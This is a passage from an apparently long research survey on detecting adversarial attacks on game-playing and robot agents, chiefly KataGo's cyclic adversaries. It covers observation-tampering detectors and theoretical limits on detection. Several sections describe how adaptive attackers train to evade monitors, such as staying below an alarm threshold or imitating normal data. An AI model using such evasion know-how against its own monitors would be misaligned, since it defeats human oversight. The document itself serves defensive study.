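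Σ *p*(*a*) · (1 − *p*(*a*))

where the sum covers all legal moves *a*. Suppose a Go position has 20 equally good moves, each with a probability of 0.05. Any of them gives an error of 0.95, exactly as expected. In another position, one move has a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative has 0.05. The alternative also gives an error of 0.95, but the expected error is only 0.095, so this move is much stronger evidence of an unusual opponent. The raw probability of a move doesn't make this distinction.

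The monitor keeps a running total of the errors, which decays so that normal randomness does not build up. When the total passes a threshold, the monitor selects the most likely policy from a fixed bank of known opponents and switches to a response trained against that policy.

To set the decay, Mridul and colleagues assume that an opponent who abandons the policy is equally likely to choose any move. In a position with 200 legal moves, the expected error would then be about 0.995. An adversary can be much harder to detect. If the normal expected error is 0.54 and the adversary plays a very unlikely move every fifth move but otherwise plays normally, its average error is only about 0.63. A running total of the excess, 0.09 per move, would reach a threshold of 5 after about 54 of the adversary's moves. In the cyclic game in which White began its trap at move 20 and the ring was lost at move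 189, White had about 85 moves in between, so this alarm would still have sounded in time.

A cumulative monitor therefore has a real advantage over one based on KataGo's win estimate, because it can collect evidence while the victim is still confident. It would collect evidence faster with a model of the adversary as well. The sequential test that Aljaafari and colleagues describe compares how likely the same data are under two hypotheses. For an opponent, the evidence is

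Σ ln(P(move | adversary) / P(move | normal opponent))

Suppose one game in a thousand is an attack, and each of the adversary's moves adds 0.5 on average to the log-likelihood ratio. To be 99% sure of an attack, the operator needs a total of about 11.5, which takes about 23 moves. But this calculation requires a model of the adversary, just as Mridul and colleagues' bank requires known opponents. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that can also detect previously unseen strategies and learn a response to them. A player who meets a new attack in a single game would have little time to learn a response.

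### Weak and novel players

An opponent model trained only on KataGo's own games would raise false alarms against most people, especially beginners, as would a density score fitted to self-play. Even a strong player with an original style could trigger a false alarm.

Adding human games to the training data would help, but it could also hide an attack. Suppose 10% of the opponents in the data are beginners, who play a certain bad move 2% of the time, while the others play it only 0.01% of the time. After one such move, the probability that the opponent is a beginner rises from 10% to about 96%. The model then assigns a higher probability to further bad moves, so they are no longer strong evidence of anything unusual. The cyclic adversary, which plays at about the level of a novice, might therefore look like a harmless beginner.

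The monitor could also judge each player by that player's own habits. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) infers a reward function from an agent's past behaviour, meaning a set of goals that would explain it. The score for a new action is

normality = (inferred reward − average reward) / standard deviation

An action with a reward 2 below the average scores −4 for a consistent agent whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only −1 for a more varied agent with a standard deviation of 2. This scoring would make allowances for an erratic beginner, and it might detect a familiar player who suddenly starts to build a trap. It couldn't help with a new account because there is no history to compare against.

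To distinguish the cyclic adversary from real beginners, the model would have to detect moves that are unlikely at every skill level. The long encirclement of the ring may qualify, since a beginner might not carry it out so consistently. A test of such a model should also include games where a strong human carries out the attack, because that player's other moves may look normal.

The gift attack would be harder to detect, because the victim makes the decisive mistake. The adversary's capture of the two stones is a natural reply, so a model of normal opponents could give it a high probability. A monitor of the opponent's moves would also miss cases where a harmless player accidentally reaches a position that KataGo misjudges.

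## Detecting tampered observations

In Go, the rules determine every transition, so a transition monitor has no false data to find. But an attacker may be able to change a robot's camera or sensor readings, or a video-game agent's image, before they reach the policy. These observation perturbations create a mismatch with the true state that a detector can look for.

### A small change with a large effect

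Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, limit how far an attacker's altered observation *x*′ can differ from the true one, *x*:

max |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε

where the maximum covers every pixel or sensor reading *i*. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, a pixel with a true value of 0.50 can become anything from 0.49 to 0.51. Their theory also limits ε to half the smallest distance between the observations of two different states, so that an altered observation still belongs to only one state.

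Within this bound, the attacker tries to change what the agent does. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, the attacker wants the most probable action for *x*′ to differ from the one for *x*. If it outputs motor commands, the attacker wants the commands for *x*′ to be far from those for *x*.

Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested agents on three Atari games with perturbations bounded by ε = 0.01. Deliberate perturbations destroyed the performance of almost every agent, but random noise within the same bound caused no significant drop. Most such tests give the attacker full access to the victim's network, but this may not always be necessary. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), perturbations can transfer between agents trained with different algorithms.

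### Comparing the observed frame with a predicted one

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, introduced a detector that works in four steps:

1. A prediction network takes the last few frames and the agent's actions and predicts the current frame.
2. The policy calculates its action probabilities for the observed frame.
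3. The policy does the same for the predicted frame.
4. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an agent playing Pong can move its paddle up, keep it still or move it down, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Frame | Up | Still | Down | Difference from predicted frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | – |
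| Observed, normal | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Observed, tampered | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.40 |

The tampered frame raises the alarm and the normal one does not. The largest possible difference is 2.

Comparing the predicted and observed frames pixel by pixel would work much less well than comparing the policy's outputs for them, because the attacker chooses the perturbation to change those outputs. Lin and colleagues used ε = 0.003 on frames of 84×84 pixels. If the attacker changed all 7,056 pixels by the full amount, the squared differences would add up to only 0.06. If the prediction network misplaced a small ball and got four pixels wrong by 0.5 each, the total would be 1.

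The method assumes that the perturbations fool the policy without fooling the prediction network, since earlier frames may also have been tampered with. It also assumes that the game is predictable. If an enemy appears at random, the predicted frame won't contain it, and the policy may react differently to the predicted and observed frames even though nobody has interfered.

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained a prediction network on a million frames from each game, then attacked the agent at half the timesteps with three kinds of perturbation. They counted an attack as a positive case only if it changed the agent's action. In all five games, the detector compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images, including one based on dropout. It also continued to work when an attack lasted 200 consecutive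 frames. In Pong, more accurate prediction networks gave better detection.

These results appear as precision-recall curves, without false positive rates. Suppose the detector had 90% precision and 90% recall, half of 1,000 timesteps were attacked, and every attack changed the action. The detector would catch 450 of the 500 attacks and raise 50 false alarms on the 500 normal steps, a false positive rate of 10%. The agents made 15 decisions per second, so at that rate an agent that was not under attack would get a false alarm about every 0.7 seconds.

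### One pattern for every frame

That test used a different perturbation for each frame. Tekgul and Marchal studied perturbations that an attacker computes once and adds to whatever the agent sees. Adding one takes about 0.03 milliseconds, and the agent has roughly 16 milliseconds between frames, so the attack can run in real time.

They built their own version of visual foresight and tested it in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The table shows averages over ten games with ε = 0.01. UAP-S, UAP-O and OSFW(U) are three kinds of precomputed perturbation.

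| Perturbation | Score without defence | Score with visual foresight | Games lost with visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for every state | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 0% |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 100% |

A possible explanation is that the prediction network treats a constant pattern as part of the background and copies it into the predicted frame. The policy would then make the same mistake on both frames, so the difference would be small. This doesn't explain why OSFW(U) did so much more damage than the other two.

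The defence also lowered the average Freeway score without an attack from 34 to 32. False alarms are a likely cause, because the agent acts on the predicted frame after each alarm.

Tekgul and Marchal's own detector, AD³, monitors the agent's actions instead of the images. In 12 normal games it learns how often each action follows each other action. During play it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these frequencies and those of the current game. Suppose that after moving up, a Pong agent normally moves up again 80% of the time, stays still 15% and moves down 5%. If an attack changes these figures to 40%, 20% and 40%, the divergence is 0.61. Another 24 normal games are used to set the threshold, which in Pong was the highest divergence in any of them.

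AD³ detected every attack in Pong without a false alarm. In Freeway its results were perfect for 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack, but for one of the others it caught only half of the attacks. It did worse in Breakout. For one agent, it caught every attack of four of the five kinds, but with a precision of only 0.7, which would mean a false alarm in about 43% of normal games if normal and attacked games were equally common. For the fifth kind, precision and recall were both 0.2. Tekgul and Marchal chose the detector's settings to give the best results for each game and agent, so performance against a new attack could be worse.

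The detector needs time to collect actions. In Breakout it ignores the first 60 steps and then evaluates the divergence over a window of 40, but a game under attack can end after 112 steps. The problem would be much worse in Go, where 362 possible moves give about 131,000 ordered pairs of moves. The victim makes only a few hundred moves in a game, so most pairs would never occur.

### Detecting and repairing a robot's readings

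A robot needs to keep moving after an alarm, so a detector is more useful if it can also estimate the true observation. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) combines a detector network with a denoiser network. The detector is an autoencoder with a memory of earlier observations, and it raises an alarm if any reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. The denoiser then replaces the suspicious readings with estimates of the true ones. If there is no alarm, the policy receives the original readings.

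To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues recorded normal observations and then added perturbations to them. The robot therefore never had to act on false readings, which could have made it fall. They used two kinds of attack for training and tested the defence against four.

The tests covered five simulated robots, each with one policy trained by TD3 and one by PPO. The table shows two of the best results and the two worst. Each row shows the result for the attack that reduced the defended robot's reward the most. The attacker did not know about the defence.

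| Robot and algorithm | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | No attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 1,017 | 8,174 | 8,935 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 454 | 4,042 | 5,438 |
| Walker2d, PPO | −38 | 1,393 | 3,980 |
| Ant, PPO | −157 | 1,042 | 5,538 |

Detection was much more consistent than recovery. In the last two rows, the detector missed fewer than 4% of the altered observations, but the robots recovered only 35% and 19% of their normal reward. The denoiser's estimates were evidently not good enough for those policies.

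The detector wrongly flagged at most 5% of normal observations. During one attack on the Hopper robot, it caught almost every altered observation but had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.82. This implies about 44 false alarms for every 100 correct ones. False alarms did little harm because the denoiser's output was usually close to the true readings. Without an attack, the defended robots kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward.

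### Consistent tampering

Some newer agents have a built-in world model, which converts each image into a shorter list of numbers, its encoding, and predicts how the encoding will change with the agent's actions. The agent uses these predictions to plan, and a monitor can also use them to measure surprise, the difference between the predicted encoding and the actual encoding of the next image.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this monitor on LeWorldModel, a world model released the same year. The agent had to push a block to the position shown in a goal image. The attacker altered the images so that the model encoded the block about 17 pixels from its true position.

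| Altered input | Largest change per pixel | AUROC | Detected at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera frame | 2/255 to 8/255 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Every camera frame | 2/255 | 0.84 | 44% |
| Every camera frame | 4/255 | 0.89 | 57% |
| Every camera frame | 8/255 | 0.91 | 59% |
| Goal image | Any | Not checked | Not checked |

Suppose the block moves one pixel per step, from 100 to 101. If the attack adds 17 to the position in only the second frame, the model predicts 101 and observes 118, which produces a large surprise. If the attack adds 17 in every frame, the model observes 117, predicts 118 and then observes 118, so the prediction matches the observation even though both are wrong. In practice the false encodings are imperfect, which may be why the monitor still detected about half of these attacks.

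The monitor can't detect a false goal image, because the model never predicts the goal. Changing the goal image by at most 4/255 per pixel reduced the agent's success rate from 87% to 32%. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal image with the first camera frame. They tried checking whether the encodings followed their usual overall distribution, but this flagged 49% to 100% of normal clips with little motion.

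The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also notes that when a system updates a state estimate over time, the estimate can pass the detector's test and still be false. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues went beyond small pixel changes and generated realistic false frames that fit the agent's recent history. These frames defeated the denoising defences tested in the paper.

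Rathbun and colleagues proved that if altered images of two different states can have the same encoding, no prediction model that uses only the encoding can be right about both. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output. A detector that uses only the encoding has the same problem. Rathbun and colleagues therefore trained the encoder itself to resist perturbations, which made four families of world models significantly more robust.

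Detection works better when tampering produces an implausible prediction. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) tested a robot model that generates a short video of the expected future before acting. The paper's detector measures how much the model's own denoiser would change this video. It achieved an AUROC of up to 1.0 on corrupted videos, but the test covered only eight tasks. The corrupted videos contained smeared and ghosted objects, so they differed clearly from normal ones.

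### A second source of information

Comparing two outputs of the same agent is less useful if both depend on the tampered image. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested robot models that write a plan before acting, with a monitor that checked whether the action matched the plan. The monitor detected a swapped object name in the plan with an AUROC of 0.996, but its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.69 for several strengths of one standard image perturbation. Even with a false positive rate of 10%, it caught only 19% to 38% of these perturbations. A likely reason is that the perturbed image changes the plan and the action together.

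A robot's joint sensors can provide an independent check on its camera images. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint angles and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should move. If the joints have moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. The system also looks for a pattern that suddenly appears and stays in one place.

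They tested it on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes for each condition:

| Condition | Success without ActFovea | Success with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern over part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Images delayed by three frames | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| No disturbance (pattern test) | 93.0% | 93.8% |

ActFovea detected a permanently frozen camera image and stopped the robot safely in all 2,000 episodes. Yu and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, but false alarms evidently did not reduce success in normal operation. The disturbances were fixed, not optimized to mislead the policy. A small perturbation that left the gripper visible in the right place might pass the check, as might an attack that altered the joint readings to match the image.

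If an attacker controls all the readings, the agent's own experience can still provide a comparison. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who replaces the true states with simulated ones. The detector calculates, for each step,

deviation = Q(state, action) − reward − γ · V(next state)

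Q is the agent's estimate of all future reward after an action, V is its estimate for a state, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose Q is 10, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. If the next state has an average value of 10, the average deviation is 0. If a slight error in the attacker's simulation makes the average value 9.5, the average deviation is 0.45.

If the agent's estimates are off by at most 0.1, the average deviation in normal operation is at most (1 + γ) × 0.1 = 0.19, so 0.45 would raise the alarm. Detection without false alarms is guaranteed only if the attacker's modelling errors shift the value by more than twice this limit, or 0.38, for every state and action. The detector also needs many observations of the same state and action, which is unrealistic in Go. It could not expose an attacker with a perfect simulation, who would cause no shift.

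### A real board has no clean version

KataGo could detect a tampered board without any of these learned detectors. A Go program can store every move of the game, replay them from the empty board and compare the result with the board it receives. Because the comparison is exact, the program would detect even one extra stone, with no threshold to set and no false alarms. This check would catch the altered inputs in Lan and colleagues' experiments, as long as the attacker couldn't also change the stored moves.

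Tekgul and Marchal note that an adversarial opponent creates natural observations instead of altering them. This applies to the cyclic attack, where replaying the game's moves gives exactly the board that KataGo received. Visual foresight would therefore fail to detect the attack. The predicted and observed boards would be identical, so KataGo's policy head would give the same probabilities for both, and the difference would always be zero.

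Denoising could even make KataGo play worse. A denoiser trained on ordinary games might treat a large ring of stones as an error and remove one of them. Even if KataGo evaluated the edited board correctly, it might miss the move that saves the real ring, because the ring is already broken on the edited board.

Ignoring true information can occasionally help against an adversarial policy. It helped the runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, because the runner could usually reach the finish line without knowing where the fallen opponent was. A Go player can't ignore the opponent's stones, because they determine which moves are legal and which groups survive.

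A useful second source in Go would therefore have to provide another evaluation of the same board, since a second camera would only confirm that the ring is there. An exact solver could provide this evaluation for small, isolated problems, and so could a network trained on cyclic positions.

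## Adversaries that adapt to the detector

Most tests of the detectors described so far measured how well they recognize attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Once Go players or robot operators rely on a detector, an attacker can train against the agent and the detector together, which makes the attack adaptive.

### Winning without setting off the alarm

Suppose that a Go server stops the game and awards it to the victim whenever an alarm sounds. The adversary then wins only if it beats the victim and the alarm stays silent. Suppose also that it can choose between two styles of attack, and that alarms are equally common in games it would win and games it would lose:

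| Style | Win rate without the alarm | Games with an alarm | Win rate with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Quiet | 50% | 4% | 48% |

An adversary trained without the alarm would settle on the loud style, which the alarm would detect 90% of the time. If it were trained with the alarm, it would switch to the quiet style, and the detection rate would fall to 4%.

In general, the attacker's problem is to

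maximize P(win), subject to P(alarm) ≤ α

where α is the highest alarm rate the attacker will accept. If α equals the false alarm rate in ordinary games, the attacked games set off the alarm no more often than any others. A common way to train under such a limit is to turn it into a penalty:

training reward = (1 for a win) − λ · (1 for an alarm)

In the example, the quiet style earns more once λ exceeds about 0.52. Training can raise λ when the alarm rate is above α and lower it when the rate is below α.

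An adversary can learn to evade a detector without knowing how it works. The cyclic adversary learned from the games it played against KataGo, and if an alarm ended the game and the adversary lost, it could learn to avoid the alarm as it would any other loss. In some of its wins, KataGo's value estimate already collapses too late for a swing alarm to help, so training would only have to make such games more common.

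The attacker needs positions that the victim misjudges, that the detector accepts and that legal play can reach. If there are none, the detector has succeeded. A test against a fixed attack can't show that there are none, because it covers only the positions that one adversary used.

### Ten detectors for images

The best-known example of detectors failing under adaptive evaluation comes from image classification. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. Each detector was meant to recognize images that an attacker had altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The ten included a kernel density score, a dropout-based uncertainty score and several networks trained to recognize altered images.

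Carlini and Wagner first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, then used attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. The table shows results on handwritten digits. The size of the change is the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Without a detector, this distance was 2.05.

| Detector | Detection of the unaware attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Size of the change |
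|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for altered images | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

Adaptive attacks defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple images. The kernel density score was one of the more effective on digits, where attackers had to make changes almost twice as large, but it was useless on colour photographs. With dropout, they had to make changes about five times as large on photographs, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten not completely broken.

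An initial adaptive attack on the dropout detector failed because its optimizer could not handle a badly scaled objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. With a different objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If testing had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed fairly robust.

Keeping the detector secret didn't help much either. An attacker who built a separate kernel density score from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with changes of the same size.

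Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a detector show that an attacker who knows about it still fails, and report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. This advice also applies to Go, but the success rates of their attacks on image classifiers may not. An image attacker can alter any pixel and calculate which changes help most, while a Go adversary controls only its own moves and depends on the victim's replies.

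### Retrained Go agents

No published experiment seems to have trained a Go adversary against a detector. The closest evidence comes from agents that researchers retrained to resist attacks, but the comparison is imperfect. Retraining corrects some of the victim's misjudgements, so a new adversary has to find others, whereas a detector leaves them all in place and the adversary only has to reach them without triggering the detector. But a detector might catch a kind of attack that retraining missed.

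KataGo's main training run began to include cyclic positions in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of self-play games. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search and in all 50 games with 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended networks for the equivalent of 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor. The adversary's win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games at 4,096 visits, still with a cyclic attack. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games (17.5%). With so few games, the true rate could be below 10% or above 30%.

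Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern with three kinds of defence. The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed against each defended network, with the May 2023 result for comparison. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Win rate (victim's visits) | Relative training cost |
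|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Ninth-round network | Iterated cyclic | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Ninth-round network | Atari cyclic | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
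| Ninth-round network | Stalling cyclic | 91% (512) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift adversary and the continuous adversary to the training data, so the May 2024 network had more protection than the December 2023 one. The big adversary still did better against the May 2024 network than the continuous adversary had done against the December 2023 one. This doesn't show that KataGo had become less robust, because the two adversaries also differed.

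The ninth-round network came from a more intensive defence. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to beat its training adversary in more than 95% of games, but new variants of the cyclic attack then defeated the final network. When both used 4,096 visits, the final network also lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it started from, so the defence seems to have weakened its ordinary play.

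The adversary's compute is so high relative to the vision transformer's because the transformer had trained for only 563 V100 days. Most of the adversary's compute was used for the original cyclic adversary, and adapting it to the transformer took about 410 more V100 days.

These results give little reason to trust a detector tuned on known attacks. For example, a detector built to find rings would still miss the gift attack.

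### KataGo's networks of 2026

The May 2024 network is the latest KataGo network with such win rates available. No one appears to have published results for a newly trained adversary against KataGo's 2026 networks.

According to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's list of specially trained networks, the developers were still training KataGo in 2025 to correct blind spots and misjudged positions. The list includes a privately fine-tuned network that may be slightly stronger in normal games than the official networks of April 2025 but may lack some of these corrections. Strength in normal play is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a network resists attacks. *Extra Networks* also warns that one very small network may be especially bad at handling huge groups, which Go networks in general already handle poorly.

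The attack on Tseng and colleagues' transformer is only weak evidence about KataGo's newer transformer networks, because Tseng's network was much weaker and had no special training on rings. Wu's encouraging remark about KataGo's corrected misjudgements concerns known positions, but a new adversary would search for other positions that KataGo misjudges.

### Attacks that imitate normal data

An attacker who can tamper with observations can limit how unusual they look. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, wrote this limit into the attacker's objective:

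minimize the victim's expected reward, subject to KL(normal ‖ attacked) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over everything the victim observes and does during an episode, one for normal operation and one under attack. Here ε limits how much the attack can change the distribution of whole episodes, not how much it can change each pixel. If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical, and a detector that uses only the victim's observations and actions can do no better than guess.

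In the simplest example, an episode lasts one step. It starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the victim has to choose the action that suits the state.

| Attack | Victim observes A | Victim observes B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Always shows the wrong state | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Illusory | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The second attack is as harmful as possible, but it reverses the proportions of A and B, which the victim would notice over many episodes. The illusory attack keeps the proportions unchanged by always showing B when the state is A, and showing A in half of the episodes where the state is B. It does less harm, because the victim still acts correctly in a third of all episodes.

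Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks. The detector combined PEDM's anomaly scores with a cumulative-sum test, set to give a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. They adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity on each task, which made the illusory attacks adaptive. They trained the standard attack only to reduce the victim's reward, with the same limit on the size of each change. Detection rates are in brackets.

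| Task | Normal reward | Reward under standard attack | Reward under illusory attack | Damage retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | 66% |
| Cartpole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | Over 99% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 67% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 71% |

The last column shows the illusory attack's damage as a share of the standard attack's. On HalfCheetah, for example, the standard attack reduced the victim's reward by about 4,240 points and the illusory attack reduced it by about 2,840. Avoiding detection therefore reduced the damage by about a third on three tasks and by almost nothing on Cartpole.

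Making an illusory attack perfect (ε = 0) can weaken the attack more. The researchers built a perfect attack for each task by showing the victim a complete simulated episode that followed the normal rules but had a false starting state. The detector flagged about 3% of these episodes, the same rate as for normal episodes. On Hopper, however, the victim kept 679 of its normal 958 points, and the attack did only 16% as much damage as the standard attack.

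The illusory attacks also took longer to train, at 10 hours on the two simpler tasks and 20 on the others, compared with 6 and 12 for the standard attack. Once trained, they needed no extra computation.

Ten people also watched short videos of Pendulum and Cartpole and marked any that looked different from normal operation. They marked 34% of the normal videos, 32% of those with illusory attacks and more than 80% of those with other attacks. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between the first two rates.

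The test conditions favoured the attacker, who knew how each environment responded to actions and could practise against the victim. The victim also had no access to its true reward during the attack. A detector like Rani and Franceschetti's, which compares rewards with expected values, might have had more success with access to the true reward.

A Go adversary can't show KataGo a false board. If its complete games had the same distribution as a normal opponent's, it would win only as often as that opponent, because the result is part of the game. An adversary that wins more often must therefore play differently at some point, but the difference may become clear only when it is too late for KataGo to save its ring of stones.

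### The price of an attack

An alarm can be useful even if an adaptive attacker can evade it. In the two-style example, the alarm reduced the adversary's best win rate from 95% to 48%. The illusory attacks also did less damage than the standard ones on three of the four control tasks. An attacker with a limited budget might give up, or attack a program without an alarm.

The Go defences partly support this argument. *Beyond the board* reports that finding attacks on the defended networks took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo. Several of the new attacks also worked less well when the victim searched more. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training against attacks could eventually make KataGo too computationally demanding to exploit.

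Defenders also have an advantage once they know about an attack. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed adversary took little computation. In their nine rounds of training, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. An alarm that caught only some attacked games could give the defender the examples needed for retraining. If the quiet style set off the alarm in 4% of games and ordinary opponents did so in 1%, the operator would expect eight alarms in 200 attacked games, compared with two in 200 ordinary games.

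The opposing argument is that the price may rise only once. An attacker who already has an adversary can adapt it, as the training costs show:

| Step | Additional V100 days |
|---|---|
| Train the original cyclic adversary | 2,223 |
| Adapt it to KataGo's networks of early 2023 | 1,155 |
| Adapt the result to the December 2023 network | 1,098 |
| Adapt the same result to the May 2024 network | 293 |

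The last two steps both started from the adversary that the second step produced. The final step used the fewest resources, although its victim had received the most training against attacks. These figures leave out failed experiments and the researchers' work, so the total resources used were higher.

People can also copy an attack without training anything, as the research team's expert did. If one attacker found an attack that evades the detector and published the games, a strong player might be able to repeat it. The computation needed to find the attack would then deter only the first attacker.

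Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change while an adversary is still learning. This could work for a program that attackers can reach only through a server. But anyone can download KataGo and train an adversary against a private copy, and they could do the same with a detector released with it.

### An adaptive test in Go

Tseng and colleagues propose a measure of robustness that could be used to quantify an alarm's benefit. It is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the agent in a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the agent does. To adapt it, a researcher could count only wins in which the alarm stays silent until the agent can no longer avoid losing. The alarm's value would be the extra computation needed to train such an adversary, compared with the same agent without an alarm.

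Experiments can give only an upper limit on the compute an attack needs, because an attack that needs less may always exist. An attacker who trained an equal of KataGo from scratch would win about half of the games by playing normally, and a good alarm should not go off during normal play. No alarm can therefore raise the compute needed to win half the games much above the compute needed to train another KataGo.

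The researcher would set the threshold on complete games against ordinary opponents, including weak human players, and keep the victim and the detector fixed while the adversary trained. Several adversaries should start training from different points, because the starting point affects which attack they find. Training from an early version of the original adversary, which did not yet use the cyclic attack, produced the gift attack, while adversaries that started from later versions found further cyclic attacks.

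Even if an adversary ended training with a low win rate, its victim might not be robust. In the iterated defence, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, which made those victims look robust. The ninth adversary then beat all three victims, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck in training.

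## What theory says can be detected

Experiments test one detector against particular adversaries, so they can't show what a better detector might achieve. Mathematical results can set limits on every detector, but they rely on assumptions that a game may not satisfy.

### Two known distributions

Suppose P is the distribution of positions in ordinary games, Q is the distribution in attacked games, and the detector's designer knows both exactly. A detector sounds an alarm on some set A of positions. Its true positive rate is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A), so

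true positive rate − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(*x*) − P(*x*)|

Each position *x* in A adds Q(*x*) − P(*x*) to the difference. The difference is therefore largest when A contains every position that is more likely under Q than under P, and this maximum is the total variation distance (TV). *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) states the same limit for a classifier that may refuse to answer. The classifier's refusal rate on unfamiliar data is at most its refusal rate on familiar data plus TV.

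For example, suppose a detector for Go distinguishes only four types of position, with these invented frequencies:

| Type of position | Ordinary games (P) | Attacked games (Q) | Q − P | Q / P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ring | 0.900 | 0.30 | −0.600 | 0.33 |
| Small ring | 0.080 | 0.10 | +0.020 | 1.25 |
| Large ring, safe | 0.019 | 0.20 | +0.181 | 10.5 |
| Large ring, vulnerable | 0.001 | 0.40 | +0.399 | 400 |

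The positive differences add up to 0.60, the total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the true and false positive rates that any use of these four types can give. An alarm on every ring reaches it, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%.

### The likelihood-ratio test

An operator who can't accept 10% false alarms needs a stricter detector. The likelihood-ratio test sounds the alarm when Q(*x*) / P(*x*) exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector with the same false positive rate has a higher true positive rate. In the example, sounding the alarm only on vulnerable large rings catches 40% of attacked positions with 0.1% false alarms. Sounding it on safe large rings as well raises these figures to 60% and 2%.

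The best threshold depends on how common attacks are. If α is the share of positions that come from attacks, the detector with the fewest total errors flags a position *x* when α · Q(*x*) > (1 − α) · P(*x*).

| Share of attacked positions (α) | Ratio needed | Positions that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | None |
| 1% | 99 | Vulnerable large rings |
| 10% | 9 | All large rings |
| 50% | 1 | All rings |
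| 90% | 0.11 | All positions |

This rule counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed attack costs more, the ratio needed is lower.

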